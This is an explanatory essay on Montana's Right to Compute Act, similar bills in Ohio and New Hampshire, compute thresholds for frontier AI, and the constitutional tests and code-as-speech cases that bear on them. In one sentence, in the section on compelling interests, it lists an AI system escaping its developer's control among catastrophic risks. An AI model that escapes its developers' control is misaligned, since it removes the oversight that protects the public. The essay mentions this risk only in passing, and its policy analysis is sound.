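# The right to compute and frontier AI safety regulation: the arguments on each side

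## Computing power and the legal terms of the dispute

A right to compute is a legal right to own computers and use them for lawful purposes, which government may restrict only for strong reasons that it has to prove. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) puts that burden on state and local government. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill in Congress that would instead require developers to justify their systems. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt work on the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval before deploying such a system, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Montana law and the bill represent opposite ends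 of the debate, though they will probably never conflict in court, because the Montana law binds no federal body and the bill is unlikely to pass.

### Compute and how to count it

People who work on AI use "compute", short for computing power, to mean both the machines and the amount of arithmetic they do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats compute as one of three technical inputs to AI. Data is the raw material, algorithms specify what to do with it, and compute carries out the operations. Montana's statute covers far more, including software, sensors and networks as well as hardware, so it applies to both a phone and a spreadsheet on that phone.

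The arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count is the total number of operations, while chip makers advertise a rate, FLOP per second. Laws about large AI models generally use the total.

Training builds a model from data. A language model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. During training the computer makes a prediction, measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the error smaller, and it works through trillions of tokens this way, a token being a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

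training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The prediction takes two of the six operations, one multiplication and one addition for each weight, and working out the corrections takes the other four. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Inference is running the finished model. Unlike training, it doesn't involve working out corrections to the model, so it takes only about two operations per parameter per token. A 500-token answer from the same model takes roughly 10^14 FLOP. The training run used as much arithmetic as 90 billion such answers, which a service giving a billion answers a day would produce in three months.

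The line between building a model and running it is slightly blurred. Sastry and colleagues divide development into design, training and "enhancement", which covers further work on a trained model, such as additional training on human feedback. Whether a legal limit on training compute counts that later work depends on how the legislature drafts the limit.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, so the models that qualify keep changing. Legislators who want to impose duties on the developers of these models need a test that someone can apply on a given day, and ability is an awkward test. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' later release, which the Orlando Advocate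 reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Many systems could meet the first definition but not the second.

A compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, avoids that dispute. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a separate bill before the U.S. Congress, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting integer operations matters because chips can do some of the work in whole numbers. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives a lower figure, 10^25, for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill.

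### What 10^25 operations means in machines

These numbers are easier to picture in terms of chips. Nvidia's specification for the H100, a data-centre chip that AI developers bought in very large numbers from 2023, lists 1,979 trillion operations a second for the SXM version at the 16-bit precision common in training. That figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. Otherwise, the peak is about 989 trillion, or 9.9 × 10^14.

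No training run keeps every chip at its peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of the peak that goes into useful work is the utilisation. Assume 40 per cent here, which is in line with the 38 to 43 per cent that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model, trained on H100s. Then:

- 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second
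- 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 operations per chip per year
- 10^25 ÷ 1.26 × 10^22 ≈ 800 chip-years
- 10^26 ÷ 1.26 × 10^22 ≈ 8,000 chip-years

A single H100 chip would take about 790 years to perform 10^25 floating-point operations. A thousand chips would take about nine and a half months, and ten thousand would take about 29 days. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would require ten times as many chips.

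The lower threshold takes about 1,070 chip-years at 30 per cent utilisation and about 640 at 50 per cent. In both cases, nobody using this hardware would reach either threshold by accident or at home. Newer chips do more operations a second, so reaching a fixed threshold takes fewer machines with each generation.

### Two tests of a law

Much of the dispute is about how closely courts should examine a restriction. By default, American courts apply rational-basis review to laws on business or property, which means they uphold a law if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose. The challenger has to rule out every conceivable relation of that kind.

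A state can easily pass this test, as *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) shows. An Oklahoma law barred opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an ophthalmologist or optometrist. The Supreme Court conceded that the requirement might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but upheld it because the legislature might have thought that more prescriptions would mean more eye examinations. Oklahoma didn't have to prove that they would, or that its legislators had actually considered this.

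Strict scrutiny shifts the burden of proof to the government, which must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. Courts apply this test when a law burdens certain fundamental rights or restricts speech because of its content. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court applied it to an Arizona town's sign code, which let political signs stay up for months but allowed signs directing people to a church service to go up only twelve hours beforehand. The town defended the code on grounds of traffic safety and appearance. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that both interests were compelling, but held that the code was not narrowly tailored because the directional signs were no uglier or more distracting than political signs, which were allowed to be much larger.

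For example, a county with an old substation might cap the electricity that computing equipment in a private house may draw, but exempt pottery kilns and car chargers. Under rational-basis review, the county would win with almost no evidence, because a strained grid is a legitimate concern and computers do draw power. The exemption would not matter, because *Lee Optical* lets a legislature deal with a problem one step at a time. Under strict scrutiny, the exemption would be a serious problem for the county. The county would have to produce evidence that the substation is in danger, and then explain why a cap on all heavy loads, or a higher price at peak hours, would not protect it equally well.

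Courts also apply an intermediate test to some rules that affect speech without regard to its content. A law that rests on a guess fails strict scrutiny, but some laws survive it. In the same year as *Reed*, the Supreme Court upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, and the lead opinion applied strict scrutiny.

Computers are ordinary property, so courts would review most rules about owning them under the rational-basis test, which lets a legislature act on a plausible fear. A right-to-compute law subjects those rules to strict scrutiny, which requires proof, or to a test close to it. That is a big change for a legislature worried about a harm that has not happened yet.

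### Freedom from interference and a claim to supply

A right like Montana's protects people only against interference by state and local government and does not entitle them to computing power. A cloud company that turns a customer away does not violate the right, and it does not help a student who can't afford a chip to get one.

A claim to supply would mean that somebody, presumably the state, owed the claimant access to compute. Sastry and colleagues note that governments have already subsidised compute for users outside the big technology companies, and their paper lists redistributing AI development and deployment across and within countries as a possible use of compute policy. These subsidies are weaker than a right because a government can remove them in its next budget.

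Public funding for computing and freedom from licensing don't have to go together. A state could pay for a large public computing centre and still require a licence for every big training run on it. Another state could provide no funding and require no licences. Someone who wants wider access to AI might reasonably prefer the first state, and someone who mainly distrusts officials would prefer the second, but both could call what they want a right to compute.

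At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 800 chip-years costs about $14 million and one of 8,000 chip-years about $140 million, before salaries and failed attempts. On paper, everyone is free to carry out a run of that size without interference, but only an organisation with that kind of money can use that freedom.

### Owning, using, training, releasing

"Regulating compute" can mean restricting any of four acts, and a good reason to restrict one may be no reason to restrict another.

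Owning machines is the earliest stage of computing that a law can restrict. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft bill that Sanders's office prepared in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. A rule like this restricts buildings and equipment before anyone has run a program there, and so before anyone could say whether the program was dangerous.

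Rules on use apply to what people do with machines they already have. Almost all inference counts as use, as do payroll, video games and weather forecasts. The prohibition on fraud, for example, covers fraud committed with any computer, regardless of its owner or size. Montana's Act itself includes a rule on use, which requires an operator that lets certain AI systems control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to draw up a risk management policy.

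Training a large model is also a use of machines, but legislators can single it out by its size with a compute threshold. The owner of 10,000 chips may run anything else on them and becomes subject to the rule only when training one model uses more than the stated amount of computation. The rule restricts a developer before any customer has seen the model. People who fear what a model might do inside the company that builds it support this early restriction, while people who think the state should wait for a harmful act object to it.

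A developer can release a model, or give other people access to it, in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell answers, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes the system an open-weight model. The evaluation bill before the U.S. Congress covers both, because it defines "deploy" to include any release, sale or other access outside the developer's custody, including open-source release. Under that definition, a company that runs its own model in-house has not deployed it, even if it relies heavily on the model. The choice between the two also affects what a regulator can do after release, because a developer can switch off a service but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

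One bill can restrict several of these acts at once. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute a superintelligent system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and would require government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models below that level. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on servers it already owns trains nothing near a threshold and releases nothing. A rule on large training runs would not affect it, nor would a moratorium on new construction, but a ban on acquiring certain models could apply to it directly. Montana's Act names only owning and using, so its protection for someone who trains a very large model, or publishes one, depends on how broadly a court reads the phrase "make use of".

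## What the right-to-compute laws say

Montana is the only state known to have enacted a general right to compute. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator from Billings, introduced it as Senate Bill 212 in January 2025. Two years earlier he had sponsored a law protecting Bitcoin miners, which the legislation-tracking firm MultiState describes as the country's first right-to-mine law (*Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, 2025). Governor Greg Gianforte signed SB 212 on 16 April. The Senate vote was unanimous, as supporters often mention, but the House divided almost entirely on party lines, voting 61 to 38 with only three Democrats in favour (Olness and Dietrich, *Senate Bill 212*, 2025).

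No court appears to have applied the Act yet, so any account of how a judge would read it is a prediction based on its wording.

### The operative sentence

Section 3 sets out the right, which protects people's ability to own computing resources privately and to "make use of" them "for lawful purposes". Government may restrict that ability only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This writes strict scrutiny into a statute. The test is perhaps slightly stricter than usual, because the word "demonstrably" calls for evidence and the Act defines a compelling interest as one that government cannot achieve through less restrictive means.

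The clause in the middle of the sentence, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", is ungrammatical and has two possible meanings. It may declare that every restriction on computing infringes those rights, in which case the government has the burden of proof from the start. Or it may limit the Act to restrictions that infringe them, in which case the challenger has to prove infringement first. A fire code that limits how many servers may stand in one room would face strict scrutiny on the first reading. It would probably escape it on the second, because ordinary safety codes rarely violate anyone's constitutional right to property. The legislature's findings in section 2 support the first reading, since they apply the same test to "any restrictions" on computing without the extra clause.

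### What counts as a resource, and as a restriction

Under Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025), computational resources include any tool or system, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", that helps people compute or store, send or use information. Taken literally, this covers a filing cabinet, though a court would presumably interpret it more narrowly. The definition's examples include algorithms and machine learning, so a trained model is probably a computational resource in its own right, along with the chips it runs on. This helps a developer who argues that training or publishing a model is one way to "make use of" computational resources, but a court could still hold that publishing a model is different from using it.

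"Government actions" covers laws, ordinances, regulations, rules, policies, conditions, tests, permits and administrative practices. Of these, tests and permits matter most for AI safety. If a state agency required a developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model, or to get a permit before a large training run, the definition would cover that requirement, and the agency would struggle to argue that a mere precondition isn't a restriction.

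The definition also covers only actions that restrict the "common or intended use" of the resources by their owner or the owner's "invitees". In land law, an invitee is someone who enters a property at the owner's invitation. Here the word presumably covers a customer who rents a cloud server, which matters because many AI developers rent their chips.

### Four listed interests, and an open list

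The Act gives four examples of a compelling interest:

- ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI develops a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending common law nuisances that data centres create, such as excessive noise

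The four examples do not include catastrophic AI risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a system that escapes its developer's control. But the definition "includes but is not limited to" these examples, so a state defending a frontier safety rule could propose a fifth. It would argue that preventing mass deaths is an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public", which is the Act's general description. It could also cite the preamble, in which the Montana Legislature noted that technology industry leaders had warned of a high risk to public health and safety from some uses of powerful computing.

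A challenger would reply that courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples beside it, and that these four examples are familiar harms that already happen. The state's position looks stronger here, because a court that has to accept reducing cooling-fan noise as a compelling interest can hardly refuse to accept preventing mass casualties as one.

The Act's list of compelling interests probably helps a state justify rules that serve modest interests more than rules that serve grave ones. Under ordinary constitutional law, a judge might well doubt that stopping noise from a data centre is a compelling interest, and the Act removes that doubt. A state worried about catastrophe would have more difficulty with the next step, showing that its rule is demonstrably necessary.

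### The duty on critical infrastructure

Only section 4 imposes a duty on people who use AI. It requires a risk management policy when a "critical" AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. An older Montana statute defines these facilities, and MultiState counts 22 categories in it. They include electric substations, dams, wastewater plants and oil refineries, according to Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*.

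The duty is light. An operator develops the policy after deploying the system, and the Act sets no deadline. The policy must be reasonable and must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the operator has already prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act doesn't require the operator to file or test the policy or, read literally, to carry it out.

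The Act's definition of "critical" also excludes many systems. A critical system is one that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one, but the Act does not define a consequential decision. It exempts systems for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, a long list of everyday software, and technology that communicates in natural language to inform users or answer their questions if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content.

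Commercial chatbots generally come with such a policy, so an operator that let a chatbot-style model run the gates of a dam could claim the exemption. The state would object that opening a gate is not answering a question, and it would probably be right, but the text doesn't cover a system that both answers questions and operates gates.

Two further clauses limit the Act's reach. Section 5 leaves intellectual property law unchanged, so an AI company can't use the right to compute as a defense when an author sues it for copying books. Under Section 6, the Act can't be interpreted as preempting federal law. A state statute couldn't do that anyway, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme.

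### How the bill changed in committee

Zolnikov's original bill placed a much heavier duty on infrastructure operators. They had to be able to disable the AI system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. They also had to put in place, test and annually review a risk management policy that included a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI system.

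The introduced bill also allowed restrictions only for a compelling interest "in public health or safety", and its list of government actions included fees. The enrolled Act, the final text that both chambers passed, has none of this.

All these changes seem to come from a single amendment, which Zolnikov requested. The Senate's energy and technology committee approved the amended bill by 13 votes to 0 on 25 February 2025, and LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) shows no later amendment in either chamber. When the full Senate debated the bill on 28 February, the Daily Montanan quoted the restriction clause without the words "public health or safety".

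Zolnikov's reasons for the changes are unclear. The amendment doesn't state them, and neither MultiState nor the Daily Montanan reports them. One plausible reason for deleting the health-and-safety wording is that the introduced bill listed fraud as an example of a public health or safety interest, which it usually isn't. The change to the shutdown duty is harder to explain. Operators may have objected to the cost, or doubted that some facilities could safely revert to manual control, but that is speculation.

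Removing the shutdown duty leaves companies that use AI with less to do, but removing "public health or safety" weakens the right by letting the government invoke a wider range of interests. Removing "fee" may also weaken it slightly, though a charge imposed by statute or ordinance would still come from a "law" or an "ordinance", and both words remain.

Some advocates still describe the introduced version of Montana's bill as the law. The Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank urging Michigan to adopt a similar statute, quoted Montana's test with the words "in public health or safety" and said the law requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review of risk management. None of these is in the Act. The mistake is easy to make because LegiScan's summary and title for the bill still refer to "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". A Michigan legislator could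 therefore vote for Montana's wording in the mistaken belief that it requires a shutdown mechanism. The State Policy Network, which also supports these laws, correctly says that the Act requires a risk management policy.

### Whom the Act can hold back

By its terms, the Act applies to every part of state and local government, since "government entity" includes the state itself and "government actions" includes "any law". But SB 212 is an ordinary statute, so it cannot bind later legislatures. If Montana's legislature later decided to license large training runs, it could repeal the Act, amend it or state that the licensing law applies despite it. Even if the legislature did none of these, a court would usually apply the later, more specific statute over the Act.

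In section 2, the legislature declared that the property and free-expression guarantees of the Montana constitution already "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use computational resources. If the Montana Supreme Court agreed, the right would be constitutional and no ordinary statute could override it. The court is not bound by the legislature's finding, however, because interpreting the constitution is the court's job. It might readily accept that the constitution protects publishing through a computer, but a fundamental right to own any amount of hardware is a much larger claim.

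The Act constrains cities, counties and state agencies more firmly than it constrains the legislature, because they cannot repeal a state statute. A county that limits private servers, or an agency that requires a permit for them, would have to meet the test in section 3 or persuade the legislature to change it. The legislature placed the Act in a chapter of the Montana code on state agency actions affecting private property, which fits its role as a limit on these bodies.

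Enforcement is another weak point because the Act names no remedy. It doesn't fine officials who violate the right, allow claims for damages, or make a losing government pay the winner's legal fees. Zhukova (2025), in *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute*, criticised the law for its vague rules and lack of penalties. A person could still ask a court to declare a rule invalid under general procedures, or raise the Act as a defence when a county tries to enforce one. But that person would have to pay for the lawsuit and could expect little more than having the rule struck down.

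Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, evidently thought it could coexist with laws on specific harms. "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," he told the Daily Montanan. In the same session he co-sponsored three bills by Jill Cohenour, a Democratic representative. One regulated health insurers' use of AI in decisions about care, another protected people's names, images and likenesses, and the third created penalties for fabricated sexual images.

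### The problem of "lawful purposes"

The Act protects computing only "for lawful purposes". Suppose Montana made it a crime to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence, and a developer challenged the ban under the Act. The state could reply that the Act doesn't apply, because unlicensed training at that scale is now a crime and the developer's purpose is therefore unlawful.

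If the state's argument were right, no prohibition could violate the Act, because every prohibition makes something unlawful. A county could ban home servers and then argue that the Act doesn't protect them because the ban made them unlawful. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a statute without effect, and a judge would most likely ask whether the purpose was lawful apart from the challenged restriction. The word "purposes" also helps the developer, because a training run is a means, and its purpose might be something legal, such as selling a translation service.

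But even on that reading, a legislature could get around the Act by forbidding a result regardless of the tool used. For example, it could make it a crime to create a serious risk of mass casualties by any means. A developer who broke that law would not be computing for a lawful purpose, and the law would apply equally to someone who created the same risk with chemicals or a truck.

A difficulty arises if the legislature adds detail to the general offence, for example a presumption that anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations without a licence creates such a risk. That would turn it back into a rule about computing, and a court would have to decide, without guidance from the Act, how much detail the offence can contain before section 3 applies.

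### Ohio's version

Of the others, Ohio's HB 392 is the most interesting because its drafters changed so much. The comparison below uses the version of the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* that a House committee reported.

| | Montana Act | Ohio HB 392 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | State and local government | Local government and state agencies, but not the General Assembly |
| Protected acts | Owning and using | Use, development, deployment and possession |
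| Test for a restriction | Demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Definition of a compelling interest | One that less restrictive means cannot achieve | One that government cannot achieve without burdening lawful computing |
| AI-run infrastructure | Policy after deployment, which must consider a recognised framework | Policy before deployment or within a reasonable period after it, which must conform to federal rules and a recognised framework |

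The Ohio right is broader than Montana's in that it explicitly covers "development" and "deployment." An Ohio developer wouldn't have to argue that training or releasing a model counts as using a computer, a question Montana's law leaves unresolved.

Ohio's version is weaker than Montana's in most other respects. Its definition of a compelling interest requires only that some burden on computing be unavoidable, while Montana's requires that no milder burden would do. The requirement of narrow tailoring may remove much of that difference in practice. Ohio's list of interests is also more useful to local officials, because it includes the "continued and reliable operation of critical infrastructure facilities". A county that caps electricity for home computing to protect an old substation could rely on that item, whereas in Montana it would have to argue for an interest that the Act doesn't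 list.

Ohio's list, like Montana's, does not mention catastrophic AI risk. It is also less clearly open to additions, because it reads "including all of the following" and lacks Montana's phrase "but is not limited to".

The biggest difference is that Ohio exempts its legislature, the General Assembly, from the test. This makes explicit that the legislature can pass a frontier safety law, which would be true in Montana even without an exemption. It also gives the word "lawful" a sensible meaning. Ohio protects "lawful use", which is most naturally read as any use that state statutes and federal law permit, so cities and agencies may not forbid more than those laws do without meeting the test.

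The bill is loosely worded, though. It says that no state agency shall "enforce" a law that restricts lawful computing unless the restriction is narrowly tailored. Read literally, that could stop an agency from enforcing an older statute that the General Assembly itself passed.

The Ohio House Technology and Innovation Committee reported House Bill 392 in June 2026. In August, the House's *House Bill 392* page showed no vote by the full House and no introduction in the Senate. The legislature was still considering bills in November, when *Monitoring the Ohio Lame-Duck Session* (Oplinger, 2026) kept a running list of them. If HB 392 does not pass both chambers by the end of the year, it lapses with the two-year session and its supporters have to introduce a new bill.

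### The model act and the other states

Much of the laws' shared language has spread through the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with businesses and circulates model bills. The preamble of ALEC's model Right to Compute Act closely matches Montana's, and Gizmodo describes the Montana law as nearly identical to the model. The resemblance alone doesn't show who copied whom. The State Policy Network credits Tanner Avery and his colleagues at the Frontier Institute for Montana's law.

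Montana's infrastructure clause refers to "ISO/IEC 4200" as an international standard for AI. The drafters almost certainly meant ISO/IEC 42001, and the Ohio bill repeats the error.

New Hampshire came closest to being the second state with such a law. HB 1124, the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026), follows Montana's wording but rewrites its awkward middle clause to say that no government entity shall restrict private computing "or otherwise infringe upon a person's rights to property, free expression, or privacy" without meeting the test. A challenger therefore clearly need not prove a separate infringement first. The bill also protects persons instead of citizens and adds privacy, which the New Hampshire constitution guarantees separately. It drops the infrastructure duty but keeps the matching item in its list of compelling interests, so it doesn't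 require AI-run facilities to write risk policies, but the state could.

A House committee endorsed the bill 15 to 0, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 11 March 2026. Its sponsor had arranged for an AI tool to testify, according to the Mackinac Center. The Senate then sent the bill to interim study, which lets legislators examine the idea between sessions but takes the bill itself no further. Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026) dates the Senate vote to 14 May and confirms that the bill did not become law.

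New Hampshire legislators also proposed a constitutional amendment, CACR 6, which failed. It would have avoided the main weakness of a statute, which is that a later legislature can repeal it by a simple majority. The Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state laws that override local ones, lists CACR 6 among the dead bills in *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026).

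The same survey, from late April 2026, lists South Carolina's H 4657 and Virginia's HB 1521 among five right-to-compute proposals, most based on ALEC's model. South Carolina's bill went to committee in January and appears to follow Montana's, according to the Mackinac Center. LSSC listed neither bill as actively moving or failed, and there is no sign that either has since become law.

Arizona's narrower law, HB 2342, was signed in the same month as Montana's Act and stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home. MultiState describes it as aimed mainly at cryptocurrency miners, though it also applies to AI. The law gives a Phoenix resident who runs an open-weight model at home some protection from the city, but it does not protect a company's data centre.

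## The case for a legal right to own and use computers

In a statement on westernmt.news, Daniel Zolnikov defended Montana's law by saying that other governments are trying to take control of modern technology, while Montana is "protecting freedom and restraining the government". A few organisations make the case more fully, mostly in testimony to state legislatures. The Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, campaigned for the Act, and ALEC circulates the model bill. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, and NetChoice, a trade association of internet businesses, have testified for similar bills elsewhere. So has the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies.

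Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute wrote much of this material. Barkley makes the case most fully in *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), which he wrote as a guest author for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. The organisations agree closely, partly because they share authors.

Supporters of a right to compute make four arguments: computers are property; computing is a means of thought and speech; general-purpose tools should be unrestricted by default, with the law aimed at harmful acts; and rules that legislators write early, based on speculation, tend to stay in force. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest, and the arguments support rights of quite different scope.

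### Computers as property

The property argument is short:

1. People have a fundamental right to acquire, keep and use property.
2. Computers, and the programs and data on them, are property.
3. Government therefore needs strong reasons before it restricts owning or using them.

The Montana Legislature's *Legislative findings* (2025) base the right partly on the state constitution's property guarantee. Morabito, ALEC's policy director, made the same argument from New Hampshire's constitution in *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*. The Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act* argues that what people do with their computing power is none of the government's business unless they hurt others or abuse public infrastructure.

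A computer is plainly property, but this alone doesn't mean that a government needs strong reasons to restrict it. American courts have let governments restrict property for ordinary reasons since the late 1930s. Car owners have to register their cars, for example, and homeowners usually can't turn their houses into slaughterhouses. Under rational-basis review, the state doesn't have to prove that either rule works.

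Owners can also turn to the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The clause makes government pay for what it takes but doesn't stop it from taking. A regulation counts as a taking only under narrow conditions:

- The government seizes or occupies the property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal scheme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, and that the rule covers movable goods as well as land.
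- The regulation leaves land with no economically beneficial use. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) concerned a state that barred a man from building houses on two beachfront plots he had bought for that purpose.
- The regulation fails the balancing test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). Judges weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of what the government did. Owners usually lose.

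A state that physically took a company's chips would therefore have to pay for them, but it very probably would not have to pay for barring the company from using them for a training run above 10^26 operations, because the company could still run other programs on the chips, rent them out or sell them. *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) is a close parallel. Federal law banned the sale of artefacts containing eagle feathers, including pieces already in private hands. The Supreme Court found no taking, since the owners could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to look at them.

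Montana's own courts have not been much more generous. In 2000 the state's voters banned game farms from charging customers to shoot captive elk. Owners sued over the lost business, and in *Kafka v. Montana Department of Fish, Wildlife and Parks* (2008) the Montana Supreme Court held that the state owed them no compensation.

The property argument is stronger as a proposal to change the law than as a description of it. Supporters can believe without contradiction that courts have been too easy on regulators for almost ninety years. But that complaint applies to kilns, cars and elk as much as to computers, so supporters of a statute that protects only computers need a reason for singling them out.

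### Computing as thought and speech

Advocates argue for a legal right to own and use computers on the ground that people think and speak with them. Barkley describes the computer, like the abacus and the slide rule before it, as an amplifier of human cognition. Chinault argued in *Testimony in Support of HB 1124* that the state does not control who may think, write or calculate, so it should not use scale or novelty as a reason to limit general-purpose computing. Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute said that people should have the same rights whether they exercise them by traditional means or with computers. NetChoice (2026) described the use of technology as "inextricably linked" with free speech, innovation and ownership.

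The argument has three premises: the law protects thought and speech, it also protects the tools people need to think and speak, and computers are such tools. If all three hold, a restriction on computers restricts thought and speech, and a court should examine it strictly.

Some restrictions on computing are obviously restrictions on speech. A state that banned private computers would silence people, much as if it had banned printing presses. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media sites, so even people with serious convictions keep a right to read and speak online. But computing includes writing a program, publishing it, running it and owning the machine it runs on, and courts have said a good deal about publishing programs but very little about running them.

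Advocates' favourite rulings come from the 1990s dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department classed Snuffle as a munition and said he did. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

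The panel based its reasoning on the nature of source code, the form in which programmers write a program. A computer can't execute source code until another program, a compiler, translates it into object code. People read source code, and cryptographers use it to state their methods exactly, as economists use graphs. The government argued that code is different because it makes a machine do something, and the panel answered that having a function doesn't remove a text's protection. The judges then found the licensing rules defective because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security and foreign policy, no deadline applied once an application reached the President, and an unsuccessful applicant could not go to court.

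Snuffle couldn't encrypt anything as submitted, because Bernstein had left out a necessary component. The panel was protecting something very close to a scientific paper, and its holding was narrow. It wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive," and took no position on object code. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who export it want to use it rather than discuss it.

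*Bernstein* is also a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never issued a decision.

The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands and binds federal trial courts in Ohio, where the right-to-compute bill is pending. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code without a licence, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A judge then considers what the code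 does when deciding how much regulation to allow. For that decision, the court pointed to intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harms are real and that its rule will directly reduce them. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

Advocates of a right to compute want the government to have to prove actual harm, and *Junger* already requires something similar when the government restricts publishing source code. But a publisher can still lose. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

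The Third Circuit narrowed the protection further in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed or registered gun manufacturer, and the company sued. The court agreed that the First Amendment covers some code but held that it does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it gave too little detail in its complaint about what its various files were and how people used them. It had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those facts.

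*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) says the decision created a new five-factor test for whether code qualifies for protection. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that technology companies had gained a better chance of protection, provided they can persuade judges that their code is expressive. Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court in August (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). In September the justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), which keeps the petition alive but doesn't mean they will hear the case.

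### AI models and the machines they run on

A trained model fits awkwardly into this line of cases. Its developers write source code for the training process, and *Junger* would protect their right to publish it. But the weights are produced by training rather than written by a person, and they are billions of numbers that no one can read as a statement of anything, so they resemble object code more than source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, took a similar position in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Because the Third Circuit left open protection for code with an expressive use, a researcher who publishes weights so that others can study how a model works has a better claim than a company that publishes them for customers to run. No appeals court appears to have decided a case about weights.

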